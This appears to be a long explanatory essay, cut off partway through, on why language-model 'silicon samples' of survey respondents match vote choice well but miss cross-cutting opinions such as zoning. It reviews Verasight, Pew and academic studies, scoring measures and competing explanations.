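# Why simulated survey respondents match vote choice but miss opinions less tied to party

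## How a language model is made to answer a survey as a particular person

A simulated respondent is a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, prompted to answer a survey question as a particular person would. The researcher writes a description of that person, called a persona, with details such as age, race, education and party. The model then picks an answer from the same list that human participants saw. A set of simulated respondents is called a silicon sample or synthetic sample. Pollsters are interested in these samples because human polls are becoming harder to run. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) estimate in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts.

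In their own experiment, they simulated 1,000 American adults and asked which party's candidate each would back in the 2026 elections for Congress. The simulated shares differed from the human ones by 1.8 percentage points, averaged over the answer options, which is close to the difference a second human poll of that size would show. But the difference was 12.8 points when the same simulated adults were asked how much they had heard about the American strike on Venezuela in January 2026, and 11.0 points when they were asked to choose between tax cuts and social spending. Morris (2025) found a larger difference on housing in an earlier test, reported in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*. In that test, 59 percent of simulated respondents wanted to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes, compared with 28 percent of people.

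Both studies come from Verasight, which sells surveys of human participants and so stands to gain if simulated respondents do poorly. But it has published its prompts and question wording, so the procedure is easy to follow and check.

### One persona from start to finish

Morris began with a poll of 1,500 American adults from June 2025. For each of them he filled in a template with nine traits: age, gender, race or ethnicity, education, income, state, region, ideology and party. His printed example is a 61-year-old white woman in Florida with a bachelor's degree, an income of $50,000 to $75,000 and moderate views. Although independents have no party, the template describes her as voting "more with the Independent party" because its party field is filled with the word "Independent".

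The prompt starts with instructions to act "as a substitute for a human respondent" and to reply with one of the listed responses, word for word. The persona follows, then the question and its answer options. The zoning question gives some background on the proposal and then offers three answers: limit local zoning rules to build more homes, keep the rules unchanged, or don't know. A program sends the whole prompt to the model once for each of the 1,500 personas and stores the replies, so every real answer has a simulated one to compare it with. A simulated respondent copied in this way from one real participant is called a digital twin.

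For the simulated adults in the 2026 Verasight study, Morris and colleagues took demographic traits from Census records. They then used statistical models, trained on about 15,000 interviews, to guess each one's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits. The report's title calls these simulated adults twins, but none of them is based on a single survey participant, so nobody can check them person by person.

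The 2025 template includes a request for the response that is "most likely" given the persona, which can distort the simulated shares. If 60 percent of the people who fit a description favour some policy, and the model estimates that figure correctly, the most likely answer for each of them is "favour", and the simulated share is 100 percent. The distortion is small on a vote question, since nearly everyone who fits the description of a loyal partisan votes the same way. It could be large on zoning, and may help to explain why no simulated respondent chose "don't know" when 29 percent of the humans did. It is unlikely to explain all of the error on zoning, because the most common human answer was to keep the rules (43 percent), while the model mostly chose to limit them.

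A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can return different answers. Some researchers therefore run each persona many times (thirty, say) and average the replies. Those averages vary less from person to person than single answers do, which makes them a poor guide to how spread out opinion is. In 2026 Morris and colleagues instead had the model state a probability for every answer option. A persona might be 65 percent likely to approve of Donald Trump's presidency, 30 percent likely to disapprove and 5 percent likely not to know. Their prompt also suggested how often people say "don't know", 2 to 5 percent of the time on presidential approval and 18 to 35 percent on obscure policies, so a good match on "don't know" answers partly reflects what the researchers already knew about polls.

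Personas come in several forms. The 2025 template is written in the second person ("You are a 61-year old woman"). *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) used a first-person persona that also stated whether the participant had voted in 2024 and what he or she thought of Trump's tariffs. The 2026 version reads like the transcript of an earlier interview. Some other templates also state the year and how closely the person follows politics.

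Pew Research Center, a nonprofit polling organisation, imitated a real interview more closely. Each twin's prompt included the usual demographic traits, the participant's turnout and vote in 2022 and 2024, and 71 further answers the person gave in a 2025 survey of political attitudes. It also included observations about the person, written by a second model told to act as a social scientist. The twin answered the survey one question at a time, and each answer was added to the prompt before the next question. The questions and options appeared in the same order and language as in the human's survey, including Spanish.

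The last step before comparison is weighting. Survey participants never mirror the population exactly, so pollsters count some of them more heavily than others: if young men are half as common in the sample as in the country, each young man counts roughly double. The share giving a certain answer is then

share = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is person i's weight and yᵢ is 1 if that person gave the answer and 0 otherwise. Morris weighted his human and simulated samples identically, and Pew's design also lets the twins carry survey weights. When twins and humans share the same traits and weights, a difference between the two shares cannot come from who is in the sample. It has to come from the answers.

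### The surveys that supply the human answers

Four American surveys serve as benchmarks in most of this research. The American National Election Studies (ANES) began in 1948 and include interviews before and after presidential elections. They are the oldest continuous series of survey data on American voting, according to the data archive ICPSR's page *American National Election Study (ANES) Series*. The General Social Survey (GSS), which the research organisation NORC has run since 1972, covers social attitudes more widely. The Cooperative Election Study has very large samples and many questions on policy. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) uses 30 policy questions from the survey's 2021 round, which had over 17,000 respondents. Pew's American Trends Panel surveys the same randomly selected adults repeatedly, so Pew could draw on their earlier answers.

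Human survey results vary by chance depending on who is sampled. To measure this variation, Morris and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 1,000 people from their own human data and calculated how far each deviated from the full set. The average deviation serves as a baseline, and an error close to it is no worse than chance would produce in an ordinary poll. Personas are easy to add to a simulated sample, but adding them does not reduce this baseline to zero or correct an error that every persona shares.

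### Ways of scoring a match

The simplest score is topline error, the gap in percentage points between the shares of simulated and human respondents who give an answer. Researchers often average this gap over all the answer options. For the zoning question, the gaps are 31 points (limit the rules), 2 points (keep them) and 29 points (don't know), which average about 21. Reporting only the 2-point gap would make the simulation look accurate.

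Individual accuracy is the share of simulated respondents who give the same answer as the real person they copy. In the 2025 Verasight test, the model gave an approving answer for about a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump, and it made errors of similar size in the opposite direction. Such errors partly cancel in the total, so the overall percentages can be tolerably close even when many individual answers are wrong.

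Accuracy also needs a comparison. If 90 percent of people hold one view, Shor and colleagues point out, a model can score 90 percent by giving everyone that view. This is the majority baseline. They measure progress beyond it with the proportionate reduction in error,

PRE = (E₁ − E₂) / E₁

where E₁ is the number of mistakes the baseline makes and E₂ the number the model makes. A score of 1 is perfect prediction, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative score is worse. At the upper end, people do not always repeat their own answers when someone asks them again. Some researchers therefore divide a model's accuracy by the participants' own consistency. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites a figure of 85 percent on the GSS, on that adjusted scale, for simulated respondents built from two-hour interviews.

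Simulated answers also often vary less than human ones, a fault known as variance compression. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 92 percent of twins chose one of the two middle options when asked how well "keeps his promises" describes Trump, compared with 43 percent of people.

The party gap is the difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give a particular answer. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that 5 percent of Democrats and 69 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance in April 2026, a gap of 64 points. Among the twins, the shares were 8 and 88 percent, a gap of 80 points. The twins exaggerated the gap, while the party groups in the 2026 Verasight study erred by drifting toward an even split.

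Regression coefficients extend the same idea to many traits at once. A researcher fits an equation such as

answer = b₀ + b₁(party) + b₂(age) + b₃(education) + error

to the human data and again to the simulated data. Each coefficient b gives the change in the answer that goes with one trait while the others stay fixed. A social scientist who wants to know whether age matters among people of the same party needs b₂ to be right, and a correct topline is no help with that.

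An invented sample shows how much these scores can differ. Fifty Democrats and 50 Republicans are asked about a proposal to relax zoning rules, and 60 people support it, 30 from each party. Half of the supporters and half of the opponents feel strongly, and the rest feel somewhat strongly. Sixty of their twins also support the proposal, but 50 of those are Democrats and 10 are Republicans, and every twin chooses a "somewhat" answer.

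| Measure | Humans | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Total support | 60% | 60% |
| Party gap (Democrats minus Republicans) | 0 points | 80 points |
| Regression coefficient for being a Democrat (support = 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation on a scale of 1 to 4 | 1.10 | 0.49 |

The topline error in total support is zero, but everything else in the table is wrong. If the ten Republican twins who support the proposal are chosen at random, about 52 of the 100 twins will match their own human on support or opposition. Giving everyone the majority answer would get 60 right, so the PRE is (40 − 48)/40, or −0.2. Scoring the four answer options separately would give an average error of 25 points and reveal the lack of strong opinions, but not the false division between the parties.

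Published studies differ in which of these tests they run, and reviewers do not always agree on which test a study ran. Argyle and colleagues' 2023 paper started this line of research. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* classes the 2023 paper's evaluation as a comparison of distributions, while *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) groups the paper with work on individual answers because of its vote predictions. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* also objects that studies usually score one question at a time. A sample could do well on each question and still misrepresent which opinions go together in the same person.

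A model can also produce a good average with very little information about individuals. Using data from the European Social Survey, *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) attributes the match between simulated and human country averages mainly to the country named in the persona. It recommends validating the quantity that a study intends to estimate. This seems right, because a pollster estimating a national total and a sociologist estimating a coefficient need the simulation to get different things right.

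### Structured and cross-cutting items

An ideologically structured item is a question whose answers follow closely from a person's party or left-right position. Two American examples are approval of Trump, where the parties differ by 64 points, and the vote for Congress. Morris and colleagues estimate that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95 percent of the variance in both. Their personas state all three traits, so the prompt already contains most of the information needed to predict the answer.

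A cross-cutting item divides people within each party about as much as it divides the parties. In the 2025 Verasight report, Morris treats a question about zoning as one that does not follow party lines closely. The question was also new. Morris put the model's knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data contains little or nothing) at September 2024, before the debate that prompted the question. Many of the human participants had no opinion either. We cannot tell from one bad result on such an item which of these properties caused it.

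Most questions fall between the extremes. Political scientists use the word "constraint" for how well a person's view on one issue predicts their views on others. When constraint is high, the word "Republican" in a persona helps predict dozens of answers. When it is low, even an ideal predictor working from the persona could not do much better than the majority baseline, so we should expect poor individual accuracy on cross-cutting items. A large topline error is harder to explain, because a model could reproduce the national split without predicting individual answers accurately.

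Whether an item is structured depends on the country. Government-funded health care for everyone divides American voters by party, while in Britain both Labour and Conservative voters largely support the National Health Service. It also changes over time. In an example from Pew Research Center, Democrats and Republicans swapped views of the social media platform X, formerly Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it. A model that had learned the parties' views of Twitter only from text written before the purchase would reverse them.

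## Four explanations and what each predicts

### How well one opinion predicts another

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, illustrated what political scientists call constraint with the example that a person who opposed a larger Social Security programme was probably a conservative who also opposed steeply progressive income taxes.

To measure constraint, he compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of the public. Both groups answered similar questions on seven issues, from federal housing to foreign aid. He calculated how strongly answers to each pair of questions were related, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The average for pairs of domestic issues was 0.53 among candidates and 0.23 among the public. The average link between issue positions and party preference was 0.39 among candidates and 0.11 among the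 public. Adding "Democrat" to a persona would therefore have helped a good deal in predicting a 1958 candidate's opinions but very little in predicting a voter's.

Some links even ran in opposite directions among candidates and the public. Candidates who favoured federal aid to schools also tended to favour an active role for the country abroad, while members of the public who favoured such aid were slightly less likely to favour that role. An observer who assumed that voters thought like politicians would therefore have done worse than one who assumed no relation. Converse attributed the difference to how political ideas spread. A few people combine positions into packages, those who follow politics closely learn from them "what goes with what", and most other people pick up only parts.

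Constraint among ordinary Americans was still low half a century later. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, by Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, analysed 13 policy questions that a panel of Americans answered twice in early 2014. About 14 percent of the variation in answers followed a single left-right dimension. Another 42 percent came from views that were stable across the two interviews but unrelated to the person's views on other issues. The remaining 45 percent came from instability in people's answers. Among state legislators, the left-right share was 55 percent.

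These shares depend on the questions. With three answer options instead of seven, the left-right share for citizens rose to 20 percent. The shares also vary by issue. Views on marijuana and immigration were fairly stable but almost unrelated to left-right position, while views on unions were neither stable nor ideological. Ideology therefore helps little in predicting any of the three. A persona with the right additional facts might still predict someone's view on marijuana, but on unions there is much less stable opinion to predict.

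### Why people change their answers

Converse also analyzed interviews with the same people about two years apart. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Party identification was far more stable than any policy opinion.

Over three interviews, people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the first answers should have predicted the third less well. He concluded that some people have fixed opinions on an issue and nearly everyone else answers at random. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. He estimated that fewer than 20 percent of the electorate had a real opinion on that question.

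John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* takes a less extreme view. Zaller described it as "essentially a synthesis and extension" of early work by Converse, according to Washington Monthly's *Remembering Philip Converse* (2015). Zaller and Feldman present the core of his account in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argue that most people hold conflicting ideas about most issues and answer a survey question by drawing on the few ideas they recall when asked. A man may believe that the poor deserve more help and also that some people on welfare cheat, and his answer depends on which thought comes to mind.

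This account also explains why earlier questions change the answers to later ones. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37 percent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73 percent of those who had just answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia. If they are right, many people have several possible answers, each with some probability, and no single answer for a model to predict.

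The main reply is that people's opinions are stable and survey questions measure them badly. A person with a fixed view can still hesitate over which box to tick if the question is vague. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) estimated that vague questions accounted for nearly all the inconsistency Converse had found. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) argued that averaging people's answers to several questions on the same broad topic reveals stable opinions.

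But Freeder, Lenz and Turney point out in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* that averaging reduces random variation whatever its source. They took Americans interviewed in both 1972 and 1976 and averaged each person's answers to four economic questions. The correlation between the two years was 0.88 for people who could correctly say which presidential candidate stood further left on all four issues, and 0.36 for people who could not do so on any. Vague questions should have made both groups' answers unstable to a similar degree, so this is good evidence that much of the instability is real. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

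Jenke and King (2026) reject both sides in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*. They repeated identical two-option questions within a single survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 percent of people changed their answer within minutes. Improving the question wording made no significant difference. They attribute much of the instability to randomness in human choice, which affects even people with real preferences. In most of their questions, people chose between two profiles with several attributes each, so the 23 percent may not apply exactly to an ordinary poll question.

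### The limit that unstable answers set

This dispute remains open, but all sides agree that people often contradict their own earlier answers. No predictor can match answers that vary at random, however much information it has about the person.

The limit can be calculated for a question with two options. Suppose each person gives their usual answer with probability q, independently each time. Two answers from the same person then agree with probability

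q² + (1 − q)²

If 77 percent of pairs agree, as in the surveys by Jenke and King, q is about 0.87. A perfect predictor would give everyone's usual answer and be right 87 percent of the time. If instead 54 percent of people never change and the other 46 percent flip a coin, 77 percent of pairs still agree, but the best possible accuracy is 54 + 23 = 77 percent. Other mixtures of people give limits between 77 and 87 percent. If 65 percent of pairs agree, the limit lies between 65 and 77 percent.

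An individual accuracy of 63 percent may therefore be close to the best possible on one question and poor on another. Also, when researchers divide a model's accuracy by people's own consistency, 100 percent is not always the maximum score. If everyone has the same q, a perfect predictor would score 87/77, or 113 percent.

Unstable answers do not explain a large error in the national share. When thousands of people change their answers at random, the changes mostly cancel, so the share stays about the same from one survey to the next.

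Random answers do weaken the correlations in human data, however, so a simulation that captured people's stable views without the noise would give answers that look more ideological than the human ones. In the 2014 data, removing instability would raise the left-right share of variation from 14 to about 25 percent, or 1.8 times. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) report in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* that party explains 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variation in simulated answers as in human ones. The two studies used different questions and measures, so the comparison is rough, but missing noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

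### Missing information about the person

The simplest explanation for poor results on cross-cutting items is that the model uses the persona reasonably, but the persona leaves out the facts that determine the answer. A person's view of a zoning proposal might depend on whether they own their home, how fast their rent is rising, or what a developer plans to build on their street. The nine traits in Morris's 2025 template include none of these, but they do include party, which is nearly all a model needs to predict a vote.

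If the personas lack the information needed to predict these opinions, every other method should do about as badly with the same personas, including a statistical model trained on real answers. Adding a relevant fact, such as home ownership, should improve accuracy for individual respondents, but adding an irrelevant one should not. The gains should be largest on issues like marijuana, where people hold stable views that their ideology does not predict, and small on issues like unions.

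If missing information is the cause, the simulated national share and party gap should both be about right, because a forecaster who cannot tell which Republicans support a proposal may still know that about half of them do. This prediction distinguishes missing information from the other explanations, but it fails on zoning, where the simulated share was 31 points too high. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* reports another result that missing information cannot explain. In Taiwan, a statistical model correctly predicted 56 percent of people's positions on independence from China, while language models given the same facts about each person predicted 23 percent, though the statistical model had also learned from other participants' answers.

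### Party as a stereotype

A model may instead infer too much from the information it has. When a persona includes the word "Republican", the model may answer with the party's position on every issue, including those on which ordinary Republicans disagree. This could explain both the successes and the failures, because answering by party gives the right vote for most people but the wrong opinion on housing for many.

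The habit could come from the people who write about politics. Politicians, journalists and activists produce much of the political text, and they tend to hold the packages of opinions that Converse found among candidates. He warned that observers often mistake the most visible citizens for the whole public. By his estimate, the most politically sophisticated 6 percent of the electorate made up more than 15 percent of the audience at a typical rally. Such people may be even more overrepresented among those who post their political opinions online.

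If stereotyping is the cause, simulated Democrats and Republicans should differ too much, even on questions where real ones barely differ. Their views on unrelated issues should correlate too strongly, and age or education should have too little effect on answers within each party. Removing party from the persona should shrink the false partisan gap on housing but make the vote predictions worse. A persona that only lacked information would produce none of these errors.

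The evidence so far is mixed. Pew's twins exaggerated the party gap on Trump's performance, but the party groups in the 2026 Verasight study showed the opposite error.

### Poor training text

A model learns about public opinion from its training text, which covers some issues much better than others. The text probably includes thousands of published polls on presidential voting, with results broken down by party, age and race, but it may include none on a zoning proposal that became news in 2025. If it includes none, the model would have to rely on related material, such as articles by economists who want more housing, and their views may differ greatly from the public's.

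Several different faults come under this heading, and they lead to different predictions:

- If the text is thin, errors should be larger on questions that pollsters seldom ask than on familiar ones that divide the parties equally.
- If it is unrepresentative, the model should err in the same direction for Democrats and Republicans, even on old issues that people have discussed at length.
- If it is out of date, errors should rise for events after the knowledge cutoff, and a newer model should do better on the same question. Adding recent news or poll results to the prompt should also help. The clearest sign would be a reversed party gap on a subject like X.

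Thin coverage is hard to separate from stereotyping because the issues that divide the parties are often the ones pollsters ask about most. Marijuana is a good test case because opinion on it cuts across party lines and pollsters have asked about it for decades. If thin coverage is the main problem, simulated opinion on marijuana should be fairly accurate, both overall and within each party. If stereotyping is the main problem, the simulated gap between the parties should still be larger than the real one.

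### The likeliest answer in place of a range

A model that knew public opinion perfectly could still produce a bad sample if it always gave the most likely answer, as instructed in Morris's 2025 template. Yet it would predict individuals better than a model that sampled from the range of answers. If 58 percent of Democrats support a proposal, answering "support" for every Democrat is right 58 percent of the time, while drawing answers at random in the correct proportions is right 51 percent of the time (0.58² + 0.42²).

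In an invented example, the public is 45 percent Democrats, 45 percent Republicans and 10 percent independents. The survey questions cover the vote, a housing proposal and a proposal on parking rules. Each simulated respondent gives the most common answer in their group, except that independents split evenly on the vote.

| Invented example | Vote for the Democrat | Housing | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|
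| Human support: Democrats / Republicans / independents | 95 / 6 / 50% | 58 / 46 / 52% | 58 / 54 / 52% |
| Total support, human | 50.5% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| Total support, simulated | 50.0% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Topline error | 0.5 points | 3.0 points | 44.4 points |
| Party gap, human | 89 points | 12 points | 4 points |
| Party gap, simulated | 100 points | 100 points | 0 points |
| Individual accuracy | 90% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
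| Majority baseline | 50.5% | 52.0% | 55.6% |

The rule does little harm on the vote, but on housing it produces false polarization. All simulated Democrats support the proposal and all simulated Republicans oppose it, although 46 percent of real Republicans are in favour. Yet overall support is only 3 points too high, so a pollster who checked only that figure would think the simulation had worked. Support is 42 points too high among Democrats, 46 points too low among Republicans and 48 points too high among independents. Weighted by group size, these errors add up to 18.9 − 20.7 + 4.8 = 3.0 points.

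Republican support is only eight points higher on parking than on housing, but that turns a narrow Republican majority against into a narrow majority in favour. Every simulated respondent therefore supports the parking proposal, which is a false consensus. The party gap disappears and the topline error jumps to 44 points. Individual accuracy is still 55.6 percent, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish this failure from the one on housing.

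If the model instead drew its answers from the correct shares, the expected totals and party gaps would be right on all three questions. But individual accuracy on housing would fall to about 51 percent, below the majority baseline, so the change would look like a step backward in a study that measured only individual accuracy.

If the errors arise because the model chooses the likeliest answer, simulated groups should be nearly unanimous, and the errors should be largest where the real group is close to evenly divided. Asking the model for probabilities should remove most of the error. Morris and colleagues asked for probabilities in 2026, but errors of 11 to 13 points remained on the Venezuela and tax questions, and choosing the likeliest answer cannot explain those.

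Bang and colleagues produced the effect deliberately. They wanted their simulated respondents to repeat their own answers as reliably as people do, so they raised the probability of each answer to a power and rescaled the results to add up to 1. For ordinary personas they used a power of 20, which turns a 58 to 42 split into more than 99 to 1. This made the respondents consistent, but those in each party converged on its most common answers. Adding randomness weakened the excessive correlations between issues but made each simulated person less consistent. Real members of a party differ from one another in lasting ways, and neither adjustment can create such differences.

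### When the explanations overlap

Stereotyping and choosing the most likely answer can both produce the false division on housing. A question like the one on parking can distinguish the two explanations, because most people in both parties favour the proposal. A model that gives each group's most common answer will show no party gap. A model that stereotypes by associating the proposal with Democrats will still show a large gap, even when asked for probabilities, because it will estimate Republican support at far below the true 54 percent.

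More than one cause can also be at work. If party is the only detail in the persona that bears on housing, choosing the likeliest answer turns a 12-point party gap into a 100-point one. Extra information can then improve the results even though the model still chooses the likeliest answer every time. Suppose 56 percent of the Democrats in the example rent their homes, and that 80 percent of these renters and 30 percent of Democratic homeowners support the housing proposal. Overall support among Democrats is still 58 percent. Once the persona mentions renting or owning, the model will answer "support" for the renters and "oppose" for the owners, and simulated support among Democrats will fall from 100 to 56 percent. This improvement alone would not show whether the original fault lay in the persona or in the way the model chose its answers. To find out, a researcher could ask the model for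 probabilities using the shorter persona. An estimate of Democratic support near 58 percent would suggest that the fault lay in the way the model chose its answers.

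## Vote choice: the successes and their limits

### GPT-3 and three presidential elections

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "silicon sample" in *Out of One, Many*, published in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, to simulate ANES participants from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. For each participant, they wrote a short first-person description covering up to ten traits: race or ethnicity, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics with family and friends, feelings about the American flag, and state of residence. The last two were not available for 2020.

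Each description ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". A language model such as GPT-3 assigns a probability to every word that could come next, so the researchers could calculate a vote from these probabilities without generating any text. They added up the probabilities of words that pointed to Trump ("Trump", "Donald", "Republican", "conservative"), did the same for Clinton, and rescaled the two sums to add up to 1. If the Trump words had a total probability of 0.30 and the Clinton words 0.10, the simulated person had a 75 percent chance of voting for Trump.

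They averaged these probabilities to get the national result. To compare individuals, they counted any probability above 50 percent as a Republican vote, which is the same as always taking the most likely answer.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share of the two-party vote, ANES | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Average Republican probability, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Tetrachoric correlation with real votes | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
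| Individual accuracy | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Majority baseline (from the first row) | 60% | 52% | 59% |

The correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 are the best-known result, and they are easy to misread as 90 to 94 percent of votes predicted correctly. A tetrachoric correlation assumes that a continuous scale lies behind each yes-or-no answer (here, how strongly someone leans Republican) and estimates how closely the two hidden scales match. When both options are equally common, it follows directly from the share of matching answers:

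correlation = sin(π × (agreement − 0.5))

Agreement of 85, 87 and 89 percent gives correlations of 0.89, 0.92 and 0.94. The correlations therefore add almost no information to the individual agreement rates, which are easier to interpret.

GPT-3's averages were less impressive. They were within 1.3 points of the ANES in 2012, but Trump's share was 4.5 points too low in 2016 and 6 points too high in 2020. The 2020 error amounts to 12 points in the margin between the two candidates.

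### What a simple party rule would score

GPT-3 made 63 to 73 percent fewer mistakes in predicting votes than a baseline that always guesses the majority choice. But the descriptions it was given stated each person's party, so a fairer baseline would predict that everyone votes for their own party.

Suppose that a share L of partisans is loyal, counting independents who lean toward a party as partisans. A share s of voters are pure independents, who lean toward neither party, and the rule has to guess their votes by tossing a coin. Its accuracy is then

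(1 − s) × L + s × 0.5

A plausible estimate for recent presidential elections is that nine in ten partisans vote for their own party. If so, and if pure independents make up 5 to 10 percent of voters, the rule predicts 86 to 88 percent of votes correctly. GPT-3 scored 85, 87 and 89 percent, so on these assumptions the two are about equally accurate.

The comparison depends on the assumed loyalty rate. With the same range for independents, the rule matches GPT-3 if 87 to 89 percent of partisans were loyal in 2012, 89 to 91 percent in 2016, and 91 to 93 percent in 2020. Anyone with the ANES data can replace the assumed rate with the actual one for each year. A difference of a few points would determine which method was more accurate, but GPT-3's overall accuracy would still not be strong evidence that it can simulate individual voters.

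The results by strength of partisanship are more informative.

| Individual accuracy of GPT-3 | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Independents who lean toward a party | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

Once party was known, there was very little left to predict about how strong partisans would vote. For weak partisans, GPT-3 was right about three-quarters of the time in both 2012 and 2016. If it had simply assigned them all to their own party's candidate, that accuracy would mean about a quarter of them deserted their party in each election, which seems high. More likely, GPT-3 often used the other traits to predict desertions that never happened, in which case the extra information made its predictions worse than if it had used party alone.

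Pure independents are the best test of whether GPT-3 could do more than apply the party rule, because that rule can't predict their votes. GPT-3 did somewhat better than a coin toss for this group in 2012 and 2016, but hardly better in 2020, when the correlation between its predictions and their real votes was 0.02. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists expect pure independents to be hard to predict, because they are the most torn between the candidates and know the least about politics. This fits the missing-information explanation, which researchers could test by giving a statistical model the same traits.

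GPT-3 matched the votes of 97 percent of Black participants in 2012, but those participants voted almost unanimously. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.31 for this group, compared with 0.69 for the whole sample.

### Beyond the vote

Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 can predict votes and, more broadly, that it reproduces how traits, attitudes and behaviour go together in the American public. In one test, they asked GPT-3 for four words describing Democrats or Republicans and mixed its lists with lists people had written. Human judges thought a person had written 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists and 61.7 percent of the human lists. GPT-3 had evidently learned how partisans talk about each other, though a model that relied on party stereotypes would also pass this test.

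The other test used 12 questions from the 2016 ANES, arranged as an interview. The researchers gave GPT-3 a participant's real answers to 11 of them and had it answer the twelfth, repeating this for each question. They measured how closely the answers to each pair of questions were related using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. The average difference between the human and simulated values was −0.026.

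That average difference is small, but positive and negative differences can cancel out even when individual pairs are far off. The questions were also mostly about demographic traits, political interest, party, ideology and voting. Apart from one on feelings about the flag, none covered the kind of opinion that divides people within parties. The result is good evidence that GPT-3 had learned the main links between social groups and parties in America, but it is little evidence of how well the model would match opinions on housing or marijuana.

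### Whether the model had already seen the results

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. It probably included much analysis of how different groups had voted in 2012 and 2016, so predicting those votes may have required little more than recall. The 2020 election is a better test because it came after the training text ended, and individual accuracy was highest in that year. GPT-3 could link Republicans with Trump without the 2020 results, since he had already been the candidate in 2016. But older text could not show how far the country had moved, and GPT-3's average prediction was furthest from the truth in 2020. This comparison is imperfect, since the 2020 descriptions lacked two traits and the 2016 average was also well off.

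Training data may therefore help in two ways. A model may have memorised the outcome of an election, or it may have learned a lasting pattern in who votes for whom. Only the pattern carries over to the next election, as long as the parties keep the same supporters.

### A second match, with errors that cancel

Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, asked whether personas need to copy real people. They calculated how common each answer was for eight traits among 5,441 participants in the 2020 ANES, then built new personas by drawing each trait separately at random in those proportions. A persona could therefore combine traits that seldom occur together, such as being a Republican and very liberal.

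In the ANES, 58.9 percent of participants chose Biden. Ten random samples run through GPT-3.5 gave him between 56.6 and 58.0 percent, and only one of the ten differed from the ANES by more than chance would explain. Personas that copied the real participants were slightly less accurate, giving him 55.6 percent.

Scrambling people's traits surprisingly improved the match, and the results by party suggest why it did no harm. Among the simulated Democrats, 99.96 percent voted for Biden, and 99.22 percent of the simulated Republicans voted for Trump. Both figures were more extreme than in the ANES, and the match was worst for independents. If nearly every persona votes by party, the total depends mostly on how many Democrats and Republicans the researchers included, and they took those numbers from the ANES. The extra Biden votes from Democrats and the extra Trump votes from Republicans then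 largely cancel out. Sun and colleagues instead credit the model with combining the eight traits successfully, but an accurate total cannot show that. They also warn that GPT-3.5 may have already learned the ANES results.

Across ten questions on other subjects, such as gun regulation, refugees and climate change, the same method matched human answers only on income inequality. Ninety-six percent of simulated respondents said it makes no difference to a family whether the man works and the woman stays at home. Ninety percent said growing racial diversity makes the country a better place to live, compared with about 55 percent of both white and Black participants in the ANES.

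The simulation reversed the gap between white and Black participants in approval of same-sex marriage. In the ANES, 70 percent of white participants and 57 percent of Black participants approved. In the simulated sample, 77 percent of white participants and 96 percent of Black participants did.

The simulated answers were too tolerant in several groups at once, so these errors do not look like party stereotypes. Sun and colleagues suspect they come from the additional training that OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 to keep it from producing harmful or discriminatory text. A model with that training may give the least offensive answer no matter whom it is simulating. This cause would be separate from missing information or scarce training text, and it would hardly affect a question about voting for Biden or Trump. The study did not test the idea by comparing models with and without such training.

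### Germany, where party settles less

If simulated respondents' success in matching American votes depends on party, it should weaken in a country where party identification predicts votes less well. In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024) tested this with the 2017 German election. They wrote German-language personas for 1,905 people who had reported their vote in a national election survey. The personas included age, education, income, religiosity, left-right position, party identification and its strength, and views on immigration and income inequality. For each persona, GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about the person's vote five times.

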